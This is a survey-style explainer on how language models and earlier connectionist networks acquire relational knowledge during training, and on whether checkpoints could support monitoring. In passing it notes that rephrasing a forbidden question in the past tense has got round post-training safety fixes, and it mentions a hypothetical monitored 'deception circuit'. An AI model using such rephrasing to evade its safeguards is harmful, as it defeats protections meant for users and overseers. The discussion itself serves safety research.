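# When language models acquire relational knowledge in pretraining, and what that means for monitoring training

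## Relational knowledge, pretraining and the case for watching it form

Relational knowledge is knowledge of how things connect, for example that Paris is the capital of France, that canaries have wings, or that an aunt is a parent's sister. Language models acquire a great deal of it during pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This knowledge builds up as a by-product of prediction, and most researchers have examined it only after training ended.

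That has begun to change because a few organisations now publish copies of their models saved at many points during training, which lets researchers study the order in which relational knowledge appears. Psychologists had already found that much smaller networks learn broad distinctions (plant or animal) before fine ones (oak or pine), a pattern they call progressive differentiation. If large models also learn in a predictable order, and in recognisable stages, some points in training may be better than others for inspecting the model or changing what it learns.

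### Facts and relations

The standard way to write a fact is as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Which entity goes first is a convention. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) writes the same fact with Paris as the subject and "capital city of" as the relation. The triplet is also a simplification. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew their facts from Wikipedia articles and found that real sentences often involve several relations at once.

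A relation is what many facts share. A model could in principle hold France–Paris, Japan–Tokyo and Kenya–Nairobi as three unconnected pairs, much as a person remembers three telephone numbers. Or it could hold something reusable. Hernandez and colleagues found evidence of the second kind in 2023, in a result on which *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* builds: for a given relation $R$, a simple formula approximates the step from subject to object inside the model,

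$$f_R(S) = W_R\, v_S + b_R .$$

Here $v_S$ is the list of numbers with which the model represents the subject. The matrix $W_R$ and the offset $b_R$ depend only on the relation, so the same pair moves France towards Paris and Japan towards Tokyo. A good fit on familiar countries doesn't show whether the model has relation-level generalisation, which means applying a relation to cases that the training text never stated. For example, a model that has read only "The capital of France is Paris" has inferred the inverse of the relation if it can say which country has Paris as its capital.

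### Loss, checkpoints and probes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it did, as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

With natural logarithms, a correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to lower the loss.

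Predicting "Paris" after "The capital of France is" accounts for a tiny share of the predictions averaged in the overall loss, so the loss barely changes when a model learns it. Researchers therefore track the log-probability of the specific answer, which also shows smaller changes than accuracy does. Suppose the probability of "Paris" rises from 0.001 to 0.3 while the model still slightly prefers "the". Accuracy based on the model's top choice is zero at both points, but the log-probability has risen from −6.9 to −1.2.

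To follow such a quantity through training, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during the run. They can load and test each one as though training had stopped there. Two open families of models supply most of these checkpoints. The first, released by the research group EleutherAI, is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for this kind of study. It has 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (another word for weights), all trained on public data in the same order. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 updates and left 154 checkpoints. One dates from before training, ten come from the first 512 updates at doubling intervals, and the rest follow every 1,000 updates. The family now also includes repeat runs from nine other random starting points, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) recommends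 using to check that a result isn't specific to one run.

Regular Pythia checkpoints are about 2.1 billion training tokens apart. In a review, Kendiukhov reports that small transformers change abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when they form the circuits that let them continue a sequence repeated from earlier in the text. If a Pythia model changed over the same interval, only one regular checkpoint would fall inside it.

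The second family is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as Pythia. *Olmo 3* (2025) is more open, providing every stage, checkpoint and datapoint of its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, including the training that follows pretraining. OLMo is closer to current practice than Pythia but less well controlled as an experiment. The developers of the strongest commercial models publish no comparable record.

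Probes are the remaining tool. When a model processes text, each layer produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that the next layers work on. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those activations. For example, a researcher could record a checkpoint's activations at the names of a hundred countries, train a probe to predict each country's continent, and test it on fifty more countries. If the probe does well, the activations contain readable information about continents. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying models' internals, that later layers may never use what a probe can read. To show that the information has a causal role, researchers have to alter it inside the model and see whether the output changes.

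### Three senses of "formed"

A checkpoint can be tested in three ways for whether it has learned that Paris is the capital of France. A probe may read the connection from the activations, the model may answer "Paris" when asked, or it may apply what it has learned to a case that its training text did not spell out. Studies using each kind of test tend to report simply that knowledge has formed, but they may place this at different points in training.

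The first two do not always occur together in finished models. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) lists several studies in which probes recovered the correct answer from a model that was giving a wrong one. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents an extreme case in which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) show how this can happen in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They taught the 410-million-parameter Pythia model the capitals of fictional countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y." Given the start of that sentence, the model supplied the right capital 99.5% of the time. Given a list entry, "- Capital of X:", it never did, even after training four times as long. The model had still learned the facts, because adding one fixed direction to its activations just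 before the answer raised accuracy on the list entry from zero to 92%. The same direction was used for all 300 countries tested, so it could not have supplied the individual capitals. A second model had first practised five ways of asking about other countries. After identical training on the new countries, it answered the list entry correctly 97.7% of the time. These experiments further trained an already pretrained model, so they do not show when anything happens in pretraining. They do mean that a checkpoint could fail a quiz on France and Paris because of how the quiz words the question, even if it has learned the fact.

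A model can also reproduce a fact in its original context and still fail to answer other questions about it. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it in at least one prompt that recreated the original passage, and as known only if the model also passed four questions about it, two in the direction of the source text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the frontier models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first working through intermediate steps. Reverse questions were harder, except when the models could pick the answer from a list. The training data of these models are secret, so outsiders cannot check which facts the text also stated in reverse. A correct reverse answer is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation here than in a controlled experiment.

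A model need not acquire relational knowledge in the three senses in order. "France" and "Paris" occur together so often that a model might answer correctly from association alone, without having learned the relation "capital". Australia is a better check, because association favours Sydney over Canberra. A probe can also miss information that the model uses, if it is encoded in a form too complicated for a simple classifier.

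### The argument for developmental windows

A window is a period in which inspecting or changing training works better than it would earlier or later. The case for expecting windows in pretraining rests on four premises:

1. Knowledge forms in an order that the training data make predictable.
2. That order falls into stages that researchers can locate.
3. Developers can detect a stage while the run is under way, before the model acts on what it has learned.
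4. Acting in that stage works better than acting before it or after it.

Each premise could be true without the next. Word learning is a simple example of the first. In studies that Barez and colleagues review, language models learn words in an order that depends mainly on how often the words occur. But models can learn things in a certain order gradually, without distinct stages. The second premise requires identifiable transitions, and researchers can look for those in saved checkpoints after the run ends.

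The different senses of "formed" begin to matter with the third, because an early warning is possible only if knowledge becomes detectable inside the model before it shows in the model's behavior. The survey finds that nearly all demonstrations of such early detection are retrospective. Researchers studied the finished mechanism, worked out what to measure, and then went back through the checkpoints.

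The fourth premise is a comparison, and testing it takes a lot of compute because every candidate moment needs its own training run. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) addresses the timing question with models of 1.7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, yet each variant occupied 32 high-end processors for six or seven days. The fourth premise can also hold where the third fails, because a developer who had learned from earlier runs when a stage arrives could act on a schedule without having to detect it.

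Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the most direct safety case for monitoring training. He compares examining a finished model to an autopsy, and wants developers to watch for the precursors of dangerous abilities during training and interfere with their formation. His most concrete suggestion concerns tasks on which a model stays at chance until its pretraining loss falls below a critical value. If researchers could tie classes of ability to such values, developers would know when to start testing for them. His other example, a "deception circuit" that developers could monitor and penalise, is hypothetical.

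*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, June 2026) argues more broadly against what it calls the "fix it in post" mentality, a phrase from film-making for leaving problems to the editing room. Developers find an unwanted behaviour in a finished model and train it away, but the fix is often brittle. For example, rephrasing a forbidden question in the past tense has been enough to get round it. The paper calls for a science that would let developers predict how a model will turn out, then intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want.

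Training records should offer three benefits that finished models cannot. First, they should improve forecasts. In earlier work on predicting which passages a model will memorise word for word, partly trained checkpoints of the same model were better predictors than smaller, fully trained models. Second, they should help researchers avoid misinterpreting what they find. Researchers once thought that neurons responding to a single category of input were a promising way to understand how networks work, but these neurons turned out to harm performance, and a study of training showed that they were left over from its early phase. Third, an account of the training process should apply to every model that process produces.

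Barez and colleagues distinguish developmental interpretability, which aims mainly to explain how abilities form, from what they call interpretability across time, which aims to forecast and intervene. The first two premises are enough for explanation, but forecasting and intervention also depend on the other two. The survey's endorsement is less independent than it looks, because Barez, Biderman and Saphra co-wrote both the survey and the position paper. The survey does acknowledge that no published system yet runs the full cycle of monitoring, intervening and re-testing at scale.

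People who work on safety usually reply that models are being released now and safety work cannot wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for short-term repairs and say their programme would supplement them. One of their own examples poses a harder problem for the fourth premise. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological hazards from the training data before pretraining began, and the resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. This intervention did not depend on monitoring training or acting at a particular stage, so anyone who proposes waiting for a window during training has to show that it works better than filtering the data beforehand.

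## How connectionist networks acquired concepts

Connectionism is a school of psychology that models the mind as a network of simple units and learning as gradual change in the strength of the connections between them. Its research on concepts provides the main theoretical reason to expect relational knowledge to form in a predictable order, which is the first of the four premises behind developmental windows. That research started from an older theory that did not involve networks, and the connectionists reused its facts as training data.

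### Quillian's hierarchy

In the late 1960s the computer scientist Ross Quillian proposed that people store general knowledge as propositions attached to a tree of concepts. "Living thing" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it, then "bird" and "fish", then kinds such as "canary". Each proposition is stored at the highest level where it holds, so "can sing" belongs to canary, "has wings" to bird and "can move" to animal. McClelland and Rogers, in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, describe how such a system would check whether a canary can move. It first looks for the proposition at "canary". If the proposition isn't there, the system climbs the tree one level at a time until it finds it or reaches the top.

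This saves space, because one entry for "has wings" covers every bird. It also lets someone who hears that a towhee is a bird immediately work out that it has wings. But people see a sparrow as a more typical bird than a penguin, while the tree places both one link below "bird". Typicality correlates with people's performance on many tasks involving meaning (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*). According to Jones and McClelland, in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, experimental findings led psychologists towards theories based on graded similarity to a typical example. Quillian's hierarchy also didn't explain how a learner would acquire the tree.

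### Hinton's family trees

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, showed that a network could learn useful categories on its own from a list of facts. He used two family trees with identical structures, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. Twelve relations, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, gave 104 facts. Colin's two aunts, for example, counted as one fact with two right answers.

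Every person and every relation had its own input unit, so nothing in the input made Colin more similar to his sister than to an Italian grandfather. The person's unit fed one group of six units and the relation's unit fed another. Both groups fed a central layer of twelve units, which led through six more to 24 output units, one per person. Each unit $j$ above the input added up the activity $y_i$ of the units below it, weighted by the connections $w_{ji}$, and squashed the total into a value between 0 and 1:

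$$x_j=\sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i,\qquad y_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_j}} .$$

For the input "Colin, aunt", the network had to switch on the output units of both aunts and leave the other 22 off. It learned by backpropagation, the method that also trains today's language models. Backpropagation measures the error $E$ at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and then changes each weight by a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the error:

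$$\Delta w_{ji}=-\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} .$$

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes and tested it on the other four. It got all four right in one run and three in a second run from different starting weights. Simple association could not have produced these answers, because the person in each test question had appeared in training with other answers but never with the correct one. Association would have favored a wrong answer, much as it favors Sydney as the capital of Australia.

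Of the six units that received the person's name, one learned mainly to separate English from Italian people. Another tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of these categories appeared in the training facts, but they make kinship easy to compute. If a unit signals that someone is old, and the relation is "husband", the network can infer that the answer is also old. Hinton called such steps micro-inferences, and each can apply to many facts. No unit coded the person's sex, probably because each of the twelve relation words already determines the sex of the answer.

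Most of the six units ignored nationality, so each English person had nearly the same internal pattern as the Italian in the same position. What the network learned about one family therefore carried over to the other. This was relation-level generalisation on a very small scale, with seven correct answers out of eight. The network could only supply the third term of a fact. Hinton wrote that he would have preferred one that could complete a fact from any two terms, but it would have been larger and slower to train. The training facts also included inverse relations, such as aunt and nephew, so many facts appeared in some form in both directions. A language model that must recall a fact in reverse after reading it in only one direction has a harder task.

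Hinton described the network only after training. He knew of no general theory of how a learner should generalise from examples, and could show only that this network generalised sensibly in a particular domain.

### The Rumelhart and Todd network

David Rumelhart and Peter Todd applied the same approach to Quillian's facts in work published in 1993. Their data covered eight living things, including the robin, canary, salmon, oak and rose, and four relations: "is a", "is", "can" and "has". Jones and McClelland count 36 possible completions and 92 true statements in this data set. One training step, for the input "robin can", goes as follows:

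1. The input unit for "robin" switches on, and its connections produce a pattern of activity in a first hidden layer. This pattern is the network's internal representation of a robin, and the same pattern serves for all four relations.
2. The input unit for "can" switches on. A second hidden layer combines its signal with the robin pattern.
3. The second hidden layer drives 36 output units, one for each possible completion. The correct output is "grow", "move" and "fly", with everything else off.
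4. Backpropagation compares the actual output with the correct one and slightly adjusts all the weights involved, including those that produce the robin pattern.

The input "robin has" should produce a different set of outputs, including wings, feathers and skin. The network doesn't store the proposition that birds have wings in any single place. If its internal patterns for the robin and the canary are similar, a weight change that helps it produce "wings" for one also helps with the other. This gives the kind of generalisation that Quillian got from his tree, but the network has to learn which items to treat alike.

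### Broad distinctions first

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland's book *Semantic Cognition* (2003) simulated the order in which this network learned concepts and compared its development with children's. The network first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual kinds from one another. This pattern is called progressive differentiation, and it appeared even though nobody had programmed the order or presented the broad categories first.

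The network separates animals from plants before it learns finer distinctions because of how corrections from different items combine. Training starts from small random weights, so every item initially produces nearly the same internal pattern, and the network gives much the same answers for a robin and an oak. In Quillian's facts, all eight items can grow, four can move, two can fly and only the canary can sing. Corrections for "grow" therefore push all the items the same way. Corrections for "move" push the four animals one way and the four plants the other, as do those for skin and roots. Together, these corrections pull the animals' patterns away from the plants' well before the weaker, more local push from "sing" has much effect.

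The number of items that share a property explains only part of this. Three of the eight items are red (the rose, the robin and the salmon), and fewer have feathers. But feathers go along with wings and flying, while redness doesn't go along with other properties. Rogers and McClelland call this tendency of properties to occur together coherent covariation, and it leads the network to group items into a category. Saxe and colleagues later derived the order of learning mathematically for a simplified network.

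The network also made systematic mistakes during training. For a time it predicted that pine trees have leaves, because the other plants in its data had them, even though it was corrected on every pass through the data. The error disappeared once the network could tell pines from other plants. This complicates checkpoint testing, because a wrong answer halfway through training may be a by-product of successful learning about the broader category, and it can appear even if the model did not make that mistake at an earlier checkpoint.

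Rogers and McClelland used the same network to explain how knowledge breaks down. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of meanings, tend to lose specific facts first and may still know that something is an animal after they can no longer say which kind. Damaging the trained network had a similar effect, because fine distinctions depend on small differences between internal patterns.

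### The evidence from children

Children also tend to learn broad distinctions first. Frank Keil (1979) asked children which descriptions could sensibly apply to which things, for example whether something could be hungry or an hour long. The youngest children made a few broad distinctions, such as between animate and inanimate things, and older children made finer ones within them. Jean Mandler and colleagues (1991) gave toddlers mixed sets of toys and recorded the order in which they touched the toys. At about 18 months, children tended to touch animals one after another, and vehicles one after another, but did not reliably separate dogs from horses.

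Appearance does not fully explain this. In *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, Rogers and McClelland emphasise that infants in their first year come to treat related things as similar even when they share few visible features, and that this ability starts with broad categories. In looking-time studies, however, Paul Quinn, Peter Eimas and colleagues found that infants of three or four months who had seen a series of cat pictures then looked longer at a dog. Mandler replied that such infants are telling pictures apart by appearance, which is different from having concepts of cats and dogs. Whether broad concepts come before fine ones therefore depends on which kind of test counts as evidence of a concept, and the same difficulty arises with probes and quizzes in language models.

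Children usually learn to say "dog" before "animal". Rogers and McClelland attribute this partly to how often adults use each word, so a learner's internal categories could develop from broad to fine even if its vocabulary does not.

The children's mistakes resemble the network's too. Jones and McClelland cite work by Rochel Gelman and Earl Williams in which children attributed legs to any animal, even one without them. They describe such errors as U-shaped development, in which performance gets worse as the child learns a generalisation, then recovers as the child learns its exceptions.

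These parallels are in the order of learning and the kinds of error. They don't show that children learn by the same mechanism, and Hinton considered backpropagation very unlike anything known to occur in the brain. The data also came from Quillian's tree, so the network recovered a hierarchy that its designers had built into the data. Ordinary experience and ordinary text may not have such a clear hierarchy.

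### Objections to learning from statistics

Jones and McClelland concede that both the task and the network were purpose-built. Someone had already divided experience into items, relations and properties, but a child has to find these divisions. This objection largely doesn't apply to language models, which learn from running text in which nobody has marked the subject or the relation. Jones and McClelland also turned the old data into sentences and used them to train a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models.

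Rogers and McClelland's *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2008) summarised their book in a journal that also printed replies from other researchers. Several critics raised a deeper objection, doubting that learning the statistics of data could ever produce real concepts. Denny Borsboom and Ingmar Visser argued that the network merely sorted data, which requires no grasp of what the data mean. Gary Marcus and Frank Keil, whose earlier research had supplied some of the developmental evidence, called the models underconstrained and psychologically implausible. Rogers and McClelland replied that the network was a deliberately simple model within a broader framework.

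In later experiments, Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look like a skunk. Younger children tended to say it was now a skunk, while older ones said it was still a raccoon. Supporters of the "theory theory" take this as evidence that concepts depend on beliefs about causes, such as what an animal has inside it or who its parents were. Rogers and McClelland reply that a network can also learn to give some properties more weight than others, because some predict much more about an item. Their reply explains the unequal weights, but it leaves open whether a network trained on which properties occur together would learn what causes what.

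Borsboom and Visser's objection would also apply to language models. But it is compatible with a predictable order of learning, because a system without understanding could still learn broad statistical patterns before fine ones.

Bayesian models offer a different explanation of the same development. Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum's *The Discovery of Structural Form* (2008) describes a program that considers explicit structures, such as trees, chains and rings, and looks for the one that best explains the data. For data $D$, a form $F$ (tree, say) and a particular structure $S$ of that form, it searches for the pair that maximises

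$$P(S,F\mid D)\;\propto\;P(D\mid S)\,P(S\mid F)\,P(F).$$

The first factor on the right is higher for structures that fit the data, and the second is higher for simple ones. The program selected a tree when it was given the features of animals. For the votes of US Supreme Court judges, it selected a chain that ran roughly from liberal to conservative. With only five features per animal, it just divided the animals into groups. It produced a tree once it had more features, and the tree became more detailed as further features were added.

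A learner that searches over explicit structures can also move from coarse to fine, so seeing that order in children or language models is not by itself evidence for the connectionist explanation. Saxe and colleagues object that the Bayesian approach doesn't explain how neurons could extract such structures from a stream of examples. In their commentary on the 2008 précis, Kemp and Tenenbaum allowed that the two approaches might be compatible, each describing the mind at a different level.

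### The relational shift

The objection most relevant to relations comes from Dedre Gentner's research on how children understand comparisons. When asked how a cloud is like a sponge, a preschooler may say that both are round and fluffy, while an adult is more likely to say that both hold water and give it back later. Gentner calls this developmental change from matching objects' features to matching relations the relational shift.

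She and Mary Jo Rattermann also studied it without asking for explanations. A child and an experimenter each had three objects that increased in size. The experimenter hid a sticker under one of hers, and the child had to look under their own object in the same relative position, for example the smallest. The sizes were staggered, so the experimenter's smallest object could look identical to the child's middle one. Three-year-olds often chose the look-alike. They did much better when the experimenter called the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", words that drew attention to their relative positions.

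The Rumelhart and Todd network has no comparable task. Its four relations are inputs that select which kind of property to list, and progressive differentiation describes how it learns to distinguish items. A cloud and a sponge share few properties, so a network that groups items by their properties would tend to keep them apart, even if it had learned well that each holds water. Knowing that a network separates plants from animals before it separates oaks from pines therefore doesn't help much in predicting when it will learn what different pairs related by "capital of" or "aunt" have in common.

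Hinton's network is the best early counterexample, since it matched people across two families by their positions alone. The task was made easier by the two family trees having the same shape and using the same relation words. Robert Leech, Denis Mareschal and Richard Cooper (2008) later modelled the relational shift with a connectionist network. Their network learned how a cause changes an object, such as how cutting changes an apple, and solved analogies by applying the same change to another object. It reproduced the shift on these simple analogies, but critics doubted that the approach would extend to analogies that depend on several connected relations.

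The shift also seems to depend more on knowledge than on age. Usha Goswami and Ann Brown found that children as young as three or four could solve picture analogies when they understood the cause involved, such as melting or cutting. If language models resemble children in this respect, a model might learn different relations at different times, generalising one while still treating another as a set of unconnected pairs.

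## Why stronger patterns are learned first

Rogers and McClelland's simulations showed broad distinctions emerging before fine ones, but they could not show which feature of the data determined this order. Saxe and colleagues worked this out by simplifying the network until they could solve its learning equations. They removed the squashing function, so that each unit only adds up its inputs. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) had already shown that such a network still learns in long plateaus and sudden improvements. In the solved equations, the time a network needs to learn a pattern depends mainly on the pattern's strength in the training data, a number that a researcher can calculate before training starts.

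### The network and its data

Take four items and seven properties, close to the example that Saxe and colleagues use:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has its own input unit, so the input $x$ for the canary is a 1 followed by three zeros. A first matrix of weights, $W^1$, turns $x$ into a hidden pattern $h = W^1x$. A second matrix, $W^2$, turns that pattern into seven predicted properties:

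$$\hat{y} = W^2 h = W^2W^1x .$$

After each item, backpropagation moves $\hat{y}$ closer to the correct column $y$, in steps proportional to a learning rate $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is small, the weights barely move during one pass through the four items. The changes from the four items then simply add up, which gives

$$\tau\frac{dW^1}{dt} = W^{2\,T}\left(\Sigma^{yx}-W^2W^1\Sigma^{x}\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dW^2}{dt} = \left(\Sigma^{yx}-W^2W^1\Sigma^{x}\right)W^{1\,T}.$$

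Here $t$ counts passes through the data, $\tau = 1/\lambda$ sets the unit of time, and $T$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The input-output correlation matrix $\Sigma^{yx}$ gives how often each property accompanied each item, so in this example it is the table above. The input correlation matrix $\Sigma^x$ gives how often inputs occurred together. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each item appears once per pass and always alone. The network can learn about the data only through these two matrices.

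### Splitting the table into modes

Singular value decomposition is a standard way of writing any table of numbers as a sum of simpler patterns:

$$\Sigma^{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,u^\alpha v^{\alpha\,T}.$$

Each term $\alpha$ is a mode, a pattern of items and properties that vary together. The vector $v^\alpha$ places each item along a distinction, for example with animals at one end and plants at the other. The vector $u^\alpha$ does the same for the properties. The singular value $s_\alpha$ is the strength of the mode.

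The strengths in this example follow from counting shared properties. Every item has three properties. The canary and salmon share two of them, as do the oak and rose, while any animal and any plant share only one. Written as a matrix, with the items in the order of the table, the counts are

$$\begin{bmatrix}3&2&1&1\\2&3&1&1\\1&1&3&2\\1&1&2&3\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(1,1,1,1)$ gives the same vector seven times as large. Multiplying it by $(1,1,-1,-1)$ gives that vector three times as large, while $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$ come back unchanged. The singular values are the square roots of these factors, so the table has four modes:

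- The general mode, with strength $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, treats all items alike. Growing counts most in it, because every item grows.
- The animal–plant mode, with strength $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, sets the canary and salmon against the oak and rose. Moving, flying and swimming belong to the animal side, and roots, bark and petals to the plant side.
- The canary–salmon mode, with strength 1, sets flying against swimming.
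- The oak–rose mode, also with strength 1, sets bark against petals.

A network that initially predicts zero for everything has a total squared error of 12, one for each 1 in the table. Learning the general mode removes 7 of the 12, learning the animal–plant mode removes 3, and learning each of the other two removes 1. The strong modes therefore explain most of the data.

### How one mode grows

When the weights start small, the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. Let $c$ be the strength of a mode in the first layer of weights and $d$ its strength in the second. Then

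$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt}=d\,(s-cd),\qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt}=c\,(s-cd).$$

The bracket is the part of the mode that the network has not yet learned. The factor in front of it comes from the other layer, because the error signal for the first layer has to travel back through the second, and the second layer can only adjust to what the first one passes on. From a small start, $c$ and $d$ are roughly equal. The strength of the mode in the whole network is their product, $a=cd$, which obeys

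$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=2a\,(s-a).$$

Biologists use the same equation for a population with a limited food supply. Growth is slow while $a$ is small, fastest when $a$ is half of $s$, and slow again near the limit. If $a_0$ is the starting strength, the solution is

$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}.$$

To find out how long learning takes, suppose the mode starts at a small value $\varepsilon$ and counts as learned when it comes within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. That takes

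$$t\approx\frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}.$$

Dividing by $s$ affects the learning time far more than the logarithm does. When $\varepsilon=0.01$, the logarithm is 4.6 for the canary–salmon mode and 5.6 for the general mode, but $s$ is 2.65 times as large for the general mode. The network finishes learning the general mode at about $2.1\tau$, the animal–plant mode at $3.0\tau$ and the two weakest modes at $4.6\tau$.

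These times mark the end of each mode's rise. The modes reach half strength much sooner, at about $1.05\tau$, $1.5\tau$ and $2.3\tau$, so the canary–salmon mode is growing before the network has fully learned the animal–plant mode.

### What the network predicts about the canary

At any moment, the network's prediction for a property of an item is the sum of each mode's contribution, $a_\alpha(t)\,u^\alpha v^\alpha$. The middle columns below give the predictions if each mode finished before the next started. The last two columns give the values from the growth curve with $a_0=0.01$.

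| Canary | General mode only | Plus animal–plant mode | Plus canary–salmon mode | At $1.8\tau$ | At $3.0\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| can move | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| can fly | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| can swim | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| has bark or petals (each) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

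With only the general mode, the network predicts the average living thing for every input. Half of the items have roots, so it predicts roots at half strength for the canary. Adding the animal–plant mode changes the prediction for the canary to that of an average animal, with moving at full strength and flying and swimming equally strong. Only the canary–salmon mode lets the network predict that the canary flies and does not swim.

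Nothing in the data supports the false prediction that canaries swim, but it still rises to a peak of about 0.30 near $1.8\tau$ before fading. The peak is below the 0.5 in the table because the modes overlap. Starting from $a_0=0.0001$ separates the modes better and raises the peak to about 0.43.

Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations and compare them with children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. They arise wherever one mode pushes a prediction up and a later one pushes it down. Gradient descent reduces the total error as quickly as possible, which may make some individual predictions worse. If the animal–plant mode arrived all at once, the squared error on "canary can swim" would rise from 0.06 to 0.25, while the total over the whole table would fall from 5 to 2. The temporary mistakes are known in advance because the signs of the modes are.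 In this table, they include salmon that fly, oaks with petals and roses with bark.

The modes a network has learned also affect how widely it generalises a new fact. Suppose someone teaches the network that canaries are warm-blooded, changing only the connections from the hidden layer to the new property. The network will extend that property to other items whose hidden patterns resemble the canary's. If it has learned only the general mode, every item gets the property at full strength. Once it has learned the animal–plant mode, the salmon still gets the property at full strength, but the oak and rose get about 0.21. Once it has learned all the modes, the salmon gets 0.37 and the plants 0.14. Children's generalisations narrow in a similar way as they grow older.

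### Why depth makes the difference

A network with a single matrix of weights between items and properties can represent exactly the same table. Two linear layers are no more powerful than one, since $W^2W^1$ is itself just a matrix. But the shallow network learns differently. The strength $b$ of each mode follows

$$\tau\frac{db}{dt}=s-b,\qquad b(t)=s\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)+b_0\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

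where $b_0$ is the starting strength. There is no second layer whose weakness could hold learning back, so every mode grows fastest at the start and slows down from there. At $t=\tau$, starting from zero, a shallow network has learned 63% of every mode. The deep network in the example has by then learned 43% of the general mode, 16% of the animal–plant mode and 7% of the canary–salmon mode.

With the same $\varepsilon$ as before, the shallow network comes within 0.01 of the general mode at $5.6\tau$ and of the canary–salmon mode at $4.6\tau$. It learns without stages or progressive differentiation. It also can't produce illusory correlations, because all the modes keep the same proportions throughout and each prediction either moves steadily to its final value or, like the canary's prediction for swimming, stays at zero.

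Transitions in a deep network look more sudden when the starting weights are smaller. A mode takes about $2.2\tau/s$ to go from 10% to 90% of its final strength, regardless of its starting strength $a_0$. Making $a_0$ a hundred times smaller delays this rise by about $2.3\tau/s$. As the starting weights get smaller, the share of the run taken up by the rise shrinks toward zero, so the rise looks like a jump on a graph of the whole run.

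In the linear theory, the mode grows exponentially during a plateau, even though the network's answers hardly change. A developer who could measure $a(t)$ directly in checkpoints would therefore see the transition coming.

### Strong patterns are not always broad ones

The theory predicts that strong modes are learned first, so broad distinctions are learned first only if they are the strong modes. Saxe and colleagues proved that broad distinctions are stronger in data generated by a simple imitation of evolution. Each property starts at the root of a family tree as present or absent and has a small chance of flipping along every branch. Items that share a recent ancestor end up similar, and the singular values fall with each step down the tree. The time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at that level. If every branch splits into four, each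 level takes about twice as long to learn as the one above it.

The order of learning depends on the data. If groups within a broad category, such as birds and fish, differ more than chance would produce, the broad distinction becomes weaker and the finer one stronger. A network could then learn "bird" before "animal". Properties such as male and female cut across the tree and form separate modes.

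A pattern can also be too weak to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues studied a category of $K_o$ items sharing $K_f$ properties, hidden among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties that vary at random. The network recovers the category only if

$$\mathrm{SNR}\times\frac{K_oK_f}{\sqrt{N_oN_f}}>1,$$

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the properties are inside the category than outside it. The threshold is low. With a ratio of 1, a network can find a group of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties.

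### How the starting weights and the optimiser change the order

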